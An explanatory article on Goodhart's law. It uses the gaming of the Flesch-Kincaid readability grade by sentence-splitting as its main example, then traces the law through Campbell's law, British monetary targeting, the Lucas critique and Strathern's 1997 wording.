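# Goodhart's law and the measures it spoils, from sentence length to test scores and AI rewards

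## What Goodhart's law says

Goodhart's law is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it this wording in 1997, according to *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on research practice by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo. Writers on schools, hospitals, monetary policy, scientific publishing and machine learning cite the law to describe much the same pattern. Someone cares about a thing that is hard to measure, finds a number that rises and falls with it, and starts rewarding the number. After a while, the number has improved, but the thing they care about has improved less or not at all.

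The goal is what somebody cares about, and the proxy is the number used to measure it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives some familiar pairs: we care about education but measure test scores, about health but measure step counts, and about good research but count citations. For a piece of writing, the goal might be that readers understand it, and the proxy might be its average sentence length.

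A proxy becomes a target once a choice, a reward or a penalty depends on it. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on New Zealand's target for hospital emergency departments, stresses the difference between a measurement and a target. A hospital needs to measure waiting times to run the department safely. The target is a constraint that someone outside the department bases on that measurement, and it seldom expresses the aim directly. New Zealand's target specified only a time, six hours, but the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, not to have everyone wait that long.

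### A sentence and its grade

Sentence length makes a good test case because anyone can do the sums. A readability formula is an equation that predicts how hard a text is to read, and one of the most widely used is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Microsoft Word will compute for any document. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, fitted it for the US Navy from reading tests on 531 enlisted personnel. The result is a year of American schooling, so a lower grade means an easier text:

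grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Here is an instruction of the kind that a ship's manual might contain.

> Do not open the cover of the boiler unless the pressure gauge has fallen to zero, because escaping steam can cause very painful burns.

It has 24 words and 36 syllables in one sentence. The formula gives 0.39 × 24 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59, which is 9.36 + 17.70 − 15.59, or about 11.5, a reading level well into the eleventh grade. A revised version adds two full stops, with the capitals that follow them, and drops the comma.

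> Do not open the cover of the boiler. Unless the pressure gauge has fallen to zero. Because escaping steam can cause very painful burns.

The words and their order are unchanged, but the average sentence has shrunk from 24 words to 8, so the first term drops from 9.36 to 3.12 and the grade falls to 5.2. The 1975 counting rules permit this. Kincaid and colleagues told users to count fragments and incomplete sentences as sentences, and gave "Where did he go?" and "Home." as an example of two sentences.

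If a writer kept the 24-word sentence whole but replaced every word with a one-syllable word, the grade would be 9.36 + 11.80 − 15.59, or about 5.6. That is the lowest grade a 24-word sentence can get, and it is still higher than the grade the original words get when two full stops divide them.

The six-grade improvement helps the reader a little. The prohibition now stands alone, so anyone who stops reading after it will leave the boiler shut. But the opening sentence now forbids opening the cover at all, and the exception comes afterwards as a fragment. "Unless the pressure gauge has fallen to zero" looks like the start of a new instruction, and the reader waits for a main clause that never comes. The same thing happens at "Because". To use the advice, a sailor has to rejoin three pieces that the original had already connected.

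A writer who was thinking about the sailor might have produced something else.

> Wait until the pressure gauge falls to zero. Only then open the cover of the boiler. Any escaping steam can cause very painful burns.

The steps now come in the order a person would take them, and each sentence is complete. The word "because" is gone, so the reader has to infer that the steam is the reason for waiting, which is easy. Like the chopped version, this one has 24 words, 36 syllables and three sentences, so both get a grade of 5.2. Someone who looks only at the grade can't tell the rewriting from the chopping, which takes a few seconds.

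### Choosing texts and changing them

How much this matters depends on how hard a process searches for, or produces, favourable values of a proxy, which is usually called optimisation pressure. For a reading grade, favourable values are low ones. An author who checks the grade once, after finishing a chapter, applies hardly any pressure. Kincaid and colleagues mention a rule that applied more, requiring the narrative parts of the technical orders for the C-5A, a military transport aircraft, to score at the tenth grade or below on a related formula. A program that generates a thousand versions of a sentence and keeps the one with the lowest grade applies more still. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that the importance of the whole problem depends on optimisation pressure, and for that reason they think the problem is especially critical for artificial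 intelligence.

Pressure can act by selection or by intervention. Selection means choosing among existing cases, as when an editor reads forty drafts of the boiler instruction and prints one. Intervention means changing a case to alter its score. For selection, it is enough that the proxy correlates with the goal. If people who write short sentences also tend to think about their readers, then picking short sentences will tend to pick good drafts, even if the shortness itself helps nobody. Intervention works only if the change that alters the score also causes an improvement in the goal. Shortening a sentence makes it easier to read only if its length was making it hard, or if the writer fixes something else along the way.

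Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four forms, and the boiler instruction illustrates the two main ones. In the *regressional form*, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. If our editor chooses the draft with the lowest grade among forty honest ones, it will probably be fairly easy, but not as easy as its grade suggests, perhaps because its hard words happen to be short, like "sump" and "flange".

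The Navy's data contain a real example. Kincaid and colleagues took 18 passages from existing training manuals, none written to suit the new formula, and measured the reading grade each required by testing how well sailors could fill in missing words. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gave its lowest grade, 6.6, to a passage on uniforms whose measured level was 9.8. The easiest passage, a talk on the sailor's role, had a measured level of 5.5 but received a grade of 8.4, and five others received lower grades. An editor who chose the passage with the lowest grade would have chosen the wrong one. The formula's average over all 18 passages was 10.7, close to the measured average of 10.9, because errors in opposite directions cancelled, but a single passage picked for its grade can still have a large error. Kincaid and colleagues describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. That seems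 generous, since in their own table the formula is off by more than one grade for 13 of the 18 passages, even though they fitted it to those same passages.

In the *adversarial form*, an agent with aims of its own exploits the gap between proxy and goal. An example is a writer who adds full stops to the boiler instruction because their pay depends on the grade. In this form, someone creates the error on purpose to gain from it, whereas in the regressional form everyone is honest and the error enters through selection.

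Kincaid and colleagues foresaw the second danger. They remarked that if a formula includes sentence length, it is fairly simple to cut sentences in two, whereas word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. They knew of two recent military formulas that left sentence length out, but they kept it because it improved the predictions in their data. The part of the formula that was easiest to game was therefore also useful, which is a common problem.

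Researchers have often used the Flesch-Kincaid grade to compare programs that rewrite sentences in plainer language. In *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) tried the trick on a large scale. They took the output of five such programs and inserted full stops at random points. For one program, Dress-Ls, adding one full stop to every sentence lowered the average grade from 5.0 to 1.4. When they also replaced the longest word of each sentence with "the", the grade fell to 0.2. They didn't test the altered text on readers, but it is hard to see how full stops in random places would help anyone.

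Their milder result is more worrying. Doctoring only a tenth of the sentences lowered the grade of Dress-Ls from 5.02 to 4.54, which put it ahead of a rival program at 4.78. Dress-Ls already led on two other automatic measures, both of which compare a program's output with simplifications written by people. The doctoring moved one of those from 0.237 to 0.233 and left the other practically unchanged, so a researcher who checked all three measures would have seen a clear winner and little sign of trouble. Tanprasert and Kauchak also point out that a program that happens to split sentences will tend to earn a better grade even if its designers weren't trying to get one.

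### Bad measures, and no measures

Goodhart's law applies only to measures that once tracked their goal. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. People often invoke the law against measures that were never any good. If the Navy had judged its manuals by the weight of the paper, the results would have been poor, but Goodhart's law would not apply, because weight never indicated a manual's quality.

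Sentence length helped predict how hard a passage was. In one of the formulas that Kincaid and colleagues recalculated, a measure of word difficulty alone accounted for 41.6 percent of the variation in how hard the passages were. Adding sentence length raised that to 57.6 percent. The formula was far from perfect, but a Navy editor in 1975 who used one like it to sort unrevised manuals would have done much better than chance.

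One can separate the two complaints by looking at cases from before anyone had a reason to care about the score. If the proxy failed to track the goal even then, it was a bad measure and a better one is needed. If it tracked the goal then but has since stopped, the pressure is the more likely cause, and a new proxy under the same pressure may well fail too. Tanprasert and Kauchak make both complaints about the Flesch-Kincaid grade. They object that adding full stops can lower the grade, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Their other objection would hold even if no researcher had ever competed on the score. The formula, they say, is based on passages by human writers that were mostly free of errors, and nobody can assume the same of machine-written text.

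It is also a mistake to conclude that nothing should be measured. *Building less-flawed metrics*, an essay largely about how metrics fail, credits them with improvements in business processes, medicine, education and academia. *Beyond Targets* notes that the hospital studies that identified perverse effects of targets also recognised real improvements. Strathern's phrase "ceases to be a good measure" is too absolute for most cases. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue that rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal, but that the failure is often only partial.

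Neth also starts from the point that we use proxies because the things we value are often too complicated to measure, and asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. A toy example shows that it can make things better or worse. Suppose the true value of a situation is the sum of its happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of the other, and neither can fall below zero. Maximising happiness brings it to about 4.25 and beauty to zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 units of each, a total of 6, but a gain for someone who started with 2 units of each, a total of 4. If beauty could fall far below zero, both would end up worse off.

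The Navy of 1975 was arguably closer to the poor starting point. Its sailors read at about a ninth- or tenth-grade level, and Kincaid and colleagues found that its training material was well above that. With manuals that hard to read, even a crude limit on sentence length might do some good, at least while most writers met it by rewriting. A publisher whose manuals were already clear would gain less from the same limit, and could lose more once its writers started meeting it by just splitting sentences.

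## How sentence length became a measure of difficulty

People had been measuring sentence length for about eighty years before the Navy's 1975 formula. Lucius Sherman, who taught English literature at the University of Nebraska from 1880, noticed that older prose writers used longer sentences than modern ones such as Macaulay and Emerson, and he began counting the words in their sentences. *The Principles of Readability* (DuBay, 2004) gives the averages Sherman published in 1893. Sentences averaged 50 words before Elizabethan times, 45 in Elizabethan times, 29 in Victorian times, and 23 among Sherman's own contemporaries.

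Sherman thought that written English was moving closer to speech and that shorter sentences made it easier to read. But he was studying literature, not testing readers, so his counts couldn't show whether anyone understood a page better. He also found that individual writers are remarkably consistent in their average sentence length. Later researchers needed this finding most, because it meant they could judge a whole book from a few samples.

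American schools turned such counts into a measure of difficulty. In the 1920s more children of immigrants were reaching secondary school, and their teachers reported that the textbooks were too hard for them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had just published a list of 10,000 English words ranked by how often writers used them, which gave researchers something objective to count. The first formula, from 1923, measured only vocabulary. Mabel Vogel and Carleton Washburne, of Winnetka, Illinois, added sentence structure in 1928.

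They started from a survey in which almost 37,000 children named books they had read and liked. Vogel and Washburne kept the 700 books that at least 25 children had named, and took the average reading-test score of each book's readers as the measure of its difficulty. They then looked for features of the text that rose and fell with that score. Sentence length was among the features they studied, but many of these overlapped, so they kept only four. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, give the resulting equation:

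reading score = 0.085 × different words + 0.101 × prepositions + 0.604 × uncommon words − 0.411 × simple sentences + 17.43

The first three counts come from a sample of 1,000 words, and the last comes from a sample of 75 sentences. A word is "uncommon" if it isn't on Thorndike's list. Anderson and Davison describe the last count as the number of clauses, but Giles (2026), in *The Error of Using Readability Formulas for Research and Practice*, lists it as the number of simple sentences. Simple sentences fit the minus sign better, since a book with more of them ought to need less reading skill.

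### From 228 elements to two

In 1935 William Gray and Bernice Leary published *What Makes a Book Readable*, the most thorough of the early studies. According to DuBay, they identified 228 elements that affect a book's readability and grouped them under content, style, format and organisation. They found that content mattered most, slightly more than style. But they could not find a way to measure content, format or organisation statistically, so they concentrated on style, where they could reliably count 64 features.

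They compared those features with the results of comprehension tests that about 800 adults took on 48 short passages. Average sentence length and the percentage of easy words had the strongest correlations with difficulty, both 0.52 ignoring the sign, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in difficulty that a feature accounts for, so sentence length alone accounted for about 27 percent. A formula with five features, including sentence length, accounted for about 42 percent.

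The formulas that followed were mostly shorter. Irving Lorge of Columbia University needed only three counts in 1944. His colleague Rudolf Flesch, a lawyer from Vienna who had come to the United States as a refugee in 1938, published a first formula in his 1943 dissertation. According to *Formula for Writing*, a review of the popular book that Flesch made from it, this formula took account of average sentence length, prefixes and suffixes, and references to people. In 1948 he replaced it with two separate scores, one for human interest and one for reading ease. The second became the most widely used readability formula of its time:

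Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means an easier text. Flesch had switched from counting prefixes and suffixes to counting syllables because syllables were easier to count and the results were statistically about the same, as he recalled in *How to Write Plain English* (1979). In that book he set the minimum score for plain English at 60. The original boiler instruction scores about 56 and the chopped version about 72, which Flesch's table labels "fairly easy" and assigns to the seventh grade.

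Word length accounts for most of the difference in Flesch scores between real publications. When Flesch analysed magazines in 1949, comics averaged at most 8 words per sentence and 123 syllables per 100 words, while scientific magazines averaged at least 29 words and 192 syllables. Those figures put their scores about 80 points apart, and sentence length contributes only 21 of those points.

Robert Gunning, who advised the United Press news agency, published his Fog Index in 1952. Adding full stops lowers the grade even more in the Fog Count, a related formula that the Navy study examined. In Kincaid and colleagues' description, each word of more than two syllables counts as three words, and the total is divided by the number of sentences. An average of 20 or more is halved to give the grade, while a lower average is reduced by 2 and then halved. Splitting a sentence therefore also spreads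 the extra count from its long words over more sentences. The original boiler instruction gets a grade of 13, and the chopped version gets 3.3.

### How a formula is fitted

*The Past, Problems, and Potential of Readability Analysis* (Lines, 2022) describes a routine that most researchers followed between 1950 and 1980. They chose countable features, tested readers on sample texts to measure how hard each was, counted the features in those texts, and used regression to find the equation that best predicted difficulty from the counts. The Navy study illustrates each step.

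The 18 passages averaged 170 words, on subjects from washing clothes in sea water to heating metal before welding it. Kincaid and colleagues deleted every fifth word and asked the sailors to fill in the blanks, a procedure called a cloze test. Each of the 531 sailors received nine passages and took a standard reading test to determine their reading grade.

They assigned a passage to the grade at which half of the readers filled in at least 35 percent of the blanks correctly. This standard was stricter than it sounds, because only the exact missing word counted, apart from minor misspellings. Earlier research had found that 35 to 40 percent on a cloze test was comparable to 75 percent on multiple-choice questions. By this rule, a passage on temporary pipe repairs required a reading grade of 6.9, and the one on preheating metal required 16.1.

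Each passage now had a measured grade, an average sentence length and an average number of syllables per word. The regression starts from an equation with three unknown numbers:

grade = a × (words ÷ sentences) + b × (syllables ÷ words) + c

The regression found the values of a, b and c that minimised the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and measured grades over all 18 passages. These were 0.39, 11.8 and −15.59, the numbers in the Flesch-Kincaid formula.

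The coefficient of 0.39 means that, between two passages with equally long words, the one whose sentences averaged ten words more tended to be about four grades harder. Nobody in the study changed a passage and tested it again, so the figure doesn't show that cutting ten words from the average sentence would make a passage four grades easier.

Flesch took his measure of difficulty from the McCall-Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, a set of school exercises from the 1920s. Each lesson has a short passage, some questions, and a table for converting the number of right answers into a reading grade. This saved researchers the work of testing readers themselves, and the lessons remained the standard criterion for decades. McLaughlin (1969) still used 390 passages from the 1961 edition to develop another formula. But the tables were based on children's results. Giles quotes Flesch's admission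 in 1948 that the children's grades were "not the best criterion for general readability", and that data on adults would have been far better but did not exist.

| Formula | What it counts | Measure of difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogel and Washburne, 1928 | Vocabulary, prepositions, simple sentences | Reading scores of children who liked each book | 0.85 |
| Gray and Leary, 1935 | Five features, including sentence length | Adults' comprehension of 48 passages | 0.65 |
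| Flesch Reading Ease, 1948 | Sentence length, syllables | Children's answers to the McCall-Crabbs lessons | 0.70 |
| Flesch-Kincaid, 1975 | Sentence length, syllables | Sailors' cloze scores on 18 passages | 0.75 |

Kincaid and colleagues did not report a correlation for the Flesch-Kincaid formula, but the grades they list for the 18 passages give a correlation of 0.75. In the Automated Readability Index, the formula behind the rule for the C-5A aircraft, adding sentence length to word length raised the share of variation explained from 30.9 to 54.4 percent. The correlation for Flesch's formula fell from 0.70 to 0.64 when researchers compared it with the 1950 edition of the McCall-Crabbs lessons.

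These figures are respectable, but Anderson and Davison argue that they make the formulas look more accurate than they are. Most come from averages over many readers, which hide differences between readers. They also come from texts of very unequal difficulty, and it is easier to rank a primer and a physics textbook than two books for seventh-graders. In a 1966 study, features of the text accounted for 80 to 85 percent of the variation in average scores. When other researchers repeated the study in 1975 with only seventh-graders and texts suited to them, the share fell to between 20 and 40 percent. An editor comparing two drafts of the same manual has the same problem, with even smaller differences between the texts.

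### Why long sentences go with hard texts

Flesch thought long sentences were harder because readers judge the meaning of the words only tentatively until they reach a full stop or another major break, and then settle on the meaning of the whole. The longer the sentence, the more they have to hold in suspense. This is plausible for a sentence with several nested clauses, but it assumes that each full stop comes where a thought is complete, which isn't the case in the chopped boiler instruction.

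Sentence length also correlates with other things that make a text hard. Long sentences tend to have more complicated grammar, and DuBay cites a study that found a correlation of 0.86 between the number of words in a sentence and a measure of how deeply its phrases are nested. Anderson and Davison suggest that a text with many unfamiliar words is usually about an unfamiliar topic, and that ignorance of the topic is the main obstacle. Something similar may be true of long sentences. The Navy's passage on preheating has long sentences partly because it has to include temperatures, types of steel and exceptions, and a sailor who knows nothing about welding would find these details hard in sentences of any length.

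Short sentences and readable text may also go together because the same writers produce both. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, a report for the Navy's personnel research centre, suggest that a good writer may just be a conscientious one. Such a writer uses plain words and simple sentences, but also organises the material well, gives examples and makes clear how one point leads to the next.

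All of these explanations would make sentence length useful for choosing texts, but only Flesch's gives a direct reason to expect that shortening sentences will help readers. Correlations in unrevised texts can't distinguish between these explanations, because short sentences, familiar subjects and careful writers tend to occur together. Someone has to shorten the sentences, leave everything else unchanged and test readers on the result, as researchers later did.

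Short sentences do not always make a text easy to read, and readability formulas cannot measure how difficult an argument is. Giles mentions a 1980 study in which two well-known formulas rated Plato's *Parmenides*, a notoriously difficult dialogue about being and unity, as suitable for children in grades four to eight.

### From a yardstick to a requirement

Newspapers adopted the formulas by choice. Flesch worked as a consultant for the Associated Press and Gunning for the United Press, and DuBay credits them with helping to bring front-page stories down from a sixteenth-grade reading level to an eleventh-grade one. The formulas became mandatory mostly where customers had little power to demand clear writing. Duffy and U'Ren point out that people buy a radar set or insurance and accept whatever manual or policy wording comes with it, so the producer has little reason to spend money on making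 it clear.

The Navy needed a requirement for clear manuals that it could enforce in a contract. It had some 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year, too many to test on sailors. Expert judges disagreed about which texts were easy to understand, whereas a formula for predicting difficulty was cheap and objective. Between 1977 and 1980 the Air Force, the Army and the Department of Defense all issued specifications that made a readability score a condition for delivering manuals.

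State governments faced the same problem with consumer documents. Duffy and U'Ren cite a 1979 survey which found that two thirds of the states requiring clear writing in consumer regulations used a readability score as the test. The documents were hard to read. On Flesch's scale, where lower scores mean harder text, he gave the standard car insurance policy 10, the *Harvard Law Review* 32, and the Internal Revenue Code minus 6.

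The further a text scores below the threshold, the harder it is to satisfy such a rule just by adding full stops. Suppose a policy scores 10 and its sentences average 40 words. Cutting them to 15 words adds about 25 points, which is still far short of 60, so the insurer would also have to replace many long words. A policy that already scores 50 could pass just by cutting its sentences from 25 words to 15. A demanding threshold may therefore force substantial rewriting of the worst documents but only mechanical changes to those that nearly pass.

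Official reading levels are still common, though many are recommendations. Giles notes that in 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration recommended an eighth-grade level for patient materials. He also quotes advice from 2022 that 90 percent of US states have specific readability guidelines that set ceilings between the third and eighth grades, and that Flesch-Kincaid is the generally accepted standard. A 2020 District of Columbia law came closer to stating the goal of understanding. Lines says it let children aged 11 or over consent to a vaccination if they could give informed consent after reading an age-appropriate information sheet. Someone still had to decide what counted as age-appropriate, and the obvious shortcut is to use a readability formula.

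School publishers came under similar pressure from their customers. Armbruster (1985) urged the committees that choose textbooks to stop demanding specific readability levels, and publishers to stop writing to formulas, arguing that these practices helped produce badly written books.

Meanwhile, the scores became much easier to get. Kincaid and colleagues describe the original Flesch formula as awkward to calculate by hand. In one study its scores had a test-retest reliability of only 0.79, against 0.99 for the Automated Readability Index, for which a modified typewriter did the counting. Kincaid and colleagues also mention a new machine that almost halved the time a Flesch count took. In the 1970s and 1980s Bell Labs put both Flesch formulas into Writer's Workbench, a program for evaluating prose, and Microsoft Word later offered them to its users.

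A writer who had to count syllables by hand would probably check a finished draft once, but Word calculates the grade level, so a writer can keep changing sentences until it falls. Our Languages' *Readability formulas, programs and tools* (2022), a Canadian government article on plain language, says that writers are often encouraged to use Word's formula to lower a text to a certain grade, and that running such a tool is sometimes all they do to find problems.

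### What the inventors advised

The people who built and studied the formulas warned against this early on. In 1934 Ralph Ojemann, who had devised a method of grading reading material for parents, said nobody should apply formulas mechanically. Gunning advised writers to use them as a guide after writing, not as a pattern beforehand. "Good writing must be alive; don't kill it with systems", he wrote in a passage that *Universal Principles of Design* reprints. According to a note on readability by Caslon, Flesch hoped for readers who "won't take the formula too seriously" and would expect only a rough estimate from it.

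Flesch did not always follow his own advice. In *How to Write Plain English*, he told readers to shorten their words and sentences until they got the score they wanted, and to "sprinkle periods over your piece of writing". He meant that they should turn subordinate clauses into separate sentences, and his book was full of other guidance. Still, readers could take his advice as permission from the score's inventor to write to the score.

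George Klare, a leading historian of the formulas, was more consistent. In 1969 he and his colleagues called the scores "rough guides", useful for analysing and placing educational material. Ten years later, as Duffy and U'Ren report, he argued that formulas could help people write more clearly as long as they did not write to the formula. He said they should look for familiar words and direct sentences, and let the score improve as a result. Duffy and U'Ren add that this differs from writing to the formula mainly in the writer's attitude, which determines whether they look for a good short word or just a short one. A military specification could set a maximum grade but had no comparable way to specify that attitude.

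Anderson and Davison argue that scholars like Klare attached conditions to the formulas, but the conditions were not part of the equations, so it was easy to use the equation and ignore the advice. They describe editors under pressure to simplify a text that might be difficult for any number of reasons. The editors replaced its hard words and split its complex sentences because the formula counted those.

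## How the law was stated, 1969 to 1997

The warnings against writing to a readability formula were about one kind of measure. From 1969, writers in psychology, economics and anthropology stated the problem as a general rule, though not always the same one.

### Campbell's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell wanted governments to treat social programmes as experiments and keep only those that worked. That meant relying on social indicators, statistics such as the crime rate or the cost of living. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he warned that the indicators would tend to become "the goal of social action" in place of the problems they imperfectly indicated. He also expected officials to change how they kept records once the public used those records to judge them.

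Campbell's example was the Chicago police. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the force, he also reformed its record-keeping, which made reported petty thefts rise sharply, as he had predicted. Campbell thought Wilson had to reform the records because, under the old system, resentful patrolmen could have made crime appear to surge just by recording the complaints they had been leaving out. Reported murders hardly changed, and Campbell concluded that some measures are easier to distort than others.

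An indicator can also improve without anyone altering the records. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and its governor cracked down on speeding. The next year there were 284, and he announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. But deaths vary from year to year, and a governor is most likely to act after an unusually bad year. The next year will usually be better whatever he does. Campbell advised administrators who needed a good result to "pick the very worst year, and the very worst social unit". After looking at more years and at neighbouring states, Campbell decided that the crackdown had probably done some good.

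The version now called Campbell's law dates from 1976. Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more it will come under "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He regarded these as two laws. He said they held "at least for the U.S. scene" and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

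Police clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that a force solves, illustrate both effects. Suppose a force solves 30 of 100 burglaries. It can corrupt the indicator by not recording 40 of the unsolved ones, which raises its rate from 30 to 50 percent without another arrest. Campbell also described burglars who got lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed. In those cases, the pressure to raise clearance rates had corrupted the justice system as well as its statistics.

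Campbell's most useful comparison was between vote counts and the census in Chicago. People trusted the census more, even though elections had elaborate safeguards against fraud and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. His other examples included school tests, body counts in Vietnam, and Soviet nail factories that made the largest nails when their target was total weight and the smallest when it was the number of nails.

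### The Bank of England's equation

Charles Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England, drew his law from a narrower problem in monetary policy. Central banks want to control inflation but can't set it directly, so in the 1970s many began to watch or steer the quantity of money. This helps only if the quantity of money has a stable relation to incomes and prices.

The Bank's economists had estimated that relation. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a research paper for the Bank, starts from the amount of money people want to hold:

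log(money wanted) = constant + a × log(real income) + log(prices) − b × log(1 + interest rate)

Real income is income adjusted for inflation. People with higher real incomes hold more money because they spend more. If all prices double, they need twice as much money to buy the same things, so Hacche gave prices a coefficient of exactly 1. A higher interest rate on other assets makes money less attractive to hold. Because the equation uses logarithms, *a* is roughly the percentage by which money holdings rise when real income rises by 1 percent.

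Hacche fitted versions of the equation to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes deposits paying interest, *a* was 0.45. If real income rose by 2 percent and prices by 5 percent, with interest rates unchanged, people would eventually want about 5.9 percent more money. Each quarter they would close about 36 percent of the remaining gap between the money they held and the money they wanted. The equation's typical error was about 1 percent of the money stock. In 1972 another economist at the Bank had judged such equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

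By then the relation was failing. In September 1971 the Bank had introduced reforms called Competition and Credit Control. These removed the ceilings on bank lending, and the main banks gave up their agreements on interest rates. Banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money left with a bank for a fixed period.

Hacche used the old equation to forecast the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than forecast in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. If the relation had held, errors that large, in either direction, would have occurred in about one quarter in twenty. The forecasts for companies' holdings were worse, with an error of over 11 percent in the third quarter of 1973. The equation for M1, a narrower measure of money, was much more accurate, with only two large errors.

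Hacche mainly blamed the reforms. Bank deposits now paid competitive interest, so companies had reason to hold more of them at any given level of income. When he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit and data up to the end of 1972, the later growth of M3 became easier to explain. He still warned that the new equation might be an unreliable guide to the future.

The relation broke because the Bank had changed the conditions under which it held. This differs somewhat from the usual account of Goodhart's law, since British banks weren't trying to meet or evade a published target for M3. The first country to publish a monetary target was West Germany, in late 1974, several months after the last quarter that Hacche examined.

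### Goodhart in Sydney

Goodhart stated his law in a paper given at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, which he reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He was describing what happens to a relation between two quantities when someone tries to control one through the other, and he did not mention targets or measures.

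Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in April might predict weddings in June, and perhaps births about a year later. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on customs that the policy did not change.

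Steele also quotes a more cautious statement by Goodhart, that past statistical relations depended on the policy of the time, so if that policy changed, "there would be no guarantee of their exact continuation in the future". This fits the British data better than the famous version does, because it allows that a relation may still survive, whereas "collapse" sounds like a forecast.

Goodhart gave a further reason for his law in a later first-person account, reprinted on a central-banking blog. Countries that adopted monetary targets tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable relation to incomes. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed to him most extreme for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. The oil shock and the property crash could explain a general deterioration, but not why the targeted measures did worst.

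Luck could explain part of this pattern. If several measures are about equally reliable, the one with the best record has probably been lucky, and it will tend to perform worse afterwards even if nobody puts pressure on it. This would explain why the chosen measure deteriorated more than the others, but not why it would end up worse than them.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986) describes research by Andersen on a range of developed economies. In each country, the measure that policy targeted was related to the economy differently from the untargeted measures. This suggests that targeting a measure changed how people responded to it, although a country might also have chosen its target because that measure was already unusual.

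In Britain the choice depended on accounting as well as the statistical record. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* (1983) explains that the Bank leaned towards broad money partly because it fitted into one set of accounts with government borrowing and other financial totals. Hacche's equation for narrow money had held up better after 1971, but narrow money did not fit into those accounts.

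Margaret Thatcher's government announced in 1980 that sterling M3, a measure of broad money, should grow by 7 to 11 percent in the first year of its new financial strategy. It grew by nearly 20 percent. Inflation, which the target was meant to reduce, still fell from 18 percent in 1980 to under 5 percent in 1983, though this came with a deep recession. By 1987 the government had stopped setting a target for broad money.

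Some of the overshoot came from existing business that M3 had not been counting. The Bank had at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and they had responded by arranging some of their customers' borrowing through channels outside M3. When the authorities removed the penalty in 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and M3 jumped. Unlike the break in 1971, this resembles the chopped boiler instruction, because the banks had improved the number while much of the borrowing continued elsewhere.

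### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic forecasting. People decide what to do partly in response to government policy. If the policy changes, their behaviour will change too, and relations found in data from the old policy can't predict the result.

The same reasoning applies to the Navy's manuals. Kincaid and colleagues tested passages whose writers had no contract that depended on the new formula. Once a contract does depend on it, writers have a new reason to shorten sentences, and the old relation between sentence length and difficulty no longer shows how much easier their manuals will be to read.

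Lucas's remedy was to build people's likely reactions into the forecast. For the manuals, a forecaster would ask what a writer gains by passing and how much effort each way of passing takes. If adding full stops takes a minute, rewriting takes an hour and the inspector checks only the grade, the forecaster should expect writers to add full stops. Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique because the critique offers forecasters this remedy. But the remedy requires them to know what people want and which tricks people can use, and a rule-maker often learns about a trick only after someone has used it.

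Goodhart accepts that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique, but he thinks it is rather more general. Authorities who set a target want to show they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. For example, a Navy officer who has to report how many manuals meet the standard has little reason to reject one whose sentences were chopped up to pass.

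### From control to accountability

Twenty years later, the law had moved from central banking to the study of how institutions judge people. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He thought accountability inevitably led to this, and he distinguished accountability from responsibility. A responsible person answers for duties defined as theirs and takes care of what others have entrusted to them.

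Strathern (1997) took up Hoskin's version in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on the growing number of procedures for auditing how British universities taught, researched and ran themselves. Her wording, in which the measure "ceases to be a good measure", is close to his, and she credited him with calling the idea Goodhart's law. By then the wording no longer mentioned monetary economics. Strathern argued that such auditing "does more than monitor" and can endanger the work it examines.

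Her historical example was the university examination. In 1792 someone at Cambridge proposed marking every answer with a number, so the best candidate could be declared "Number One". *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, a blog essay, quotes her account of what followed. Once people could measure human performance, they could set targets for it, and an examination result became something a student ought to achieve. "The more examination performance becomes an expectation, the poorer it becomes as a discriminator", she wrote, meaning that it becomes worse at distinguishing one student's performance from another's.

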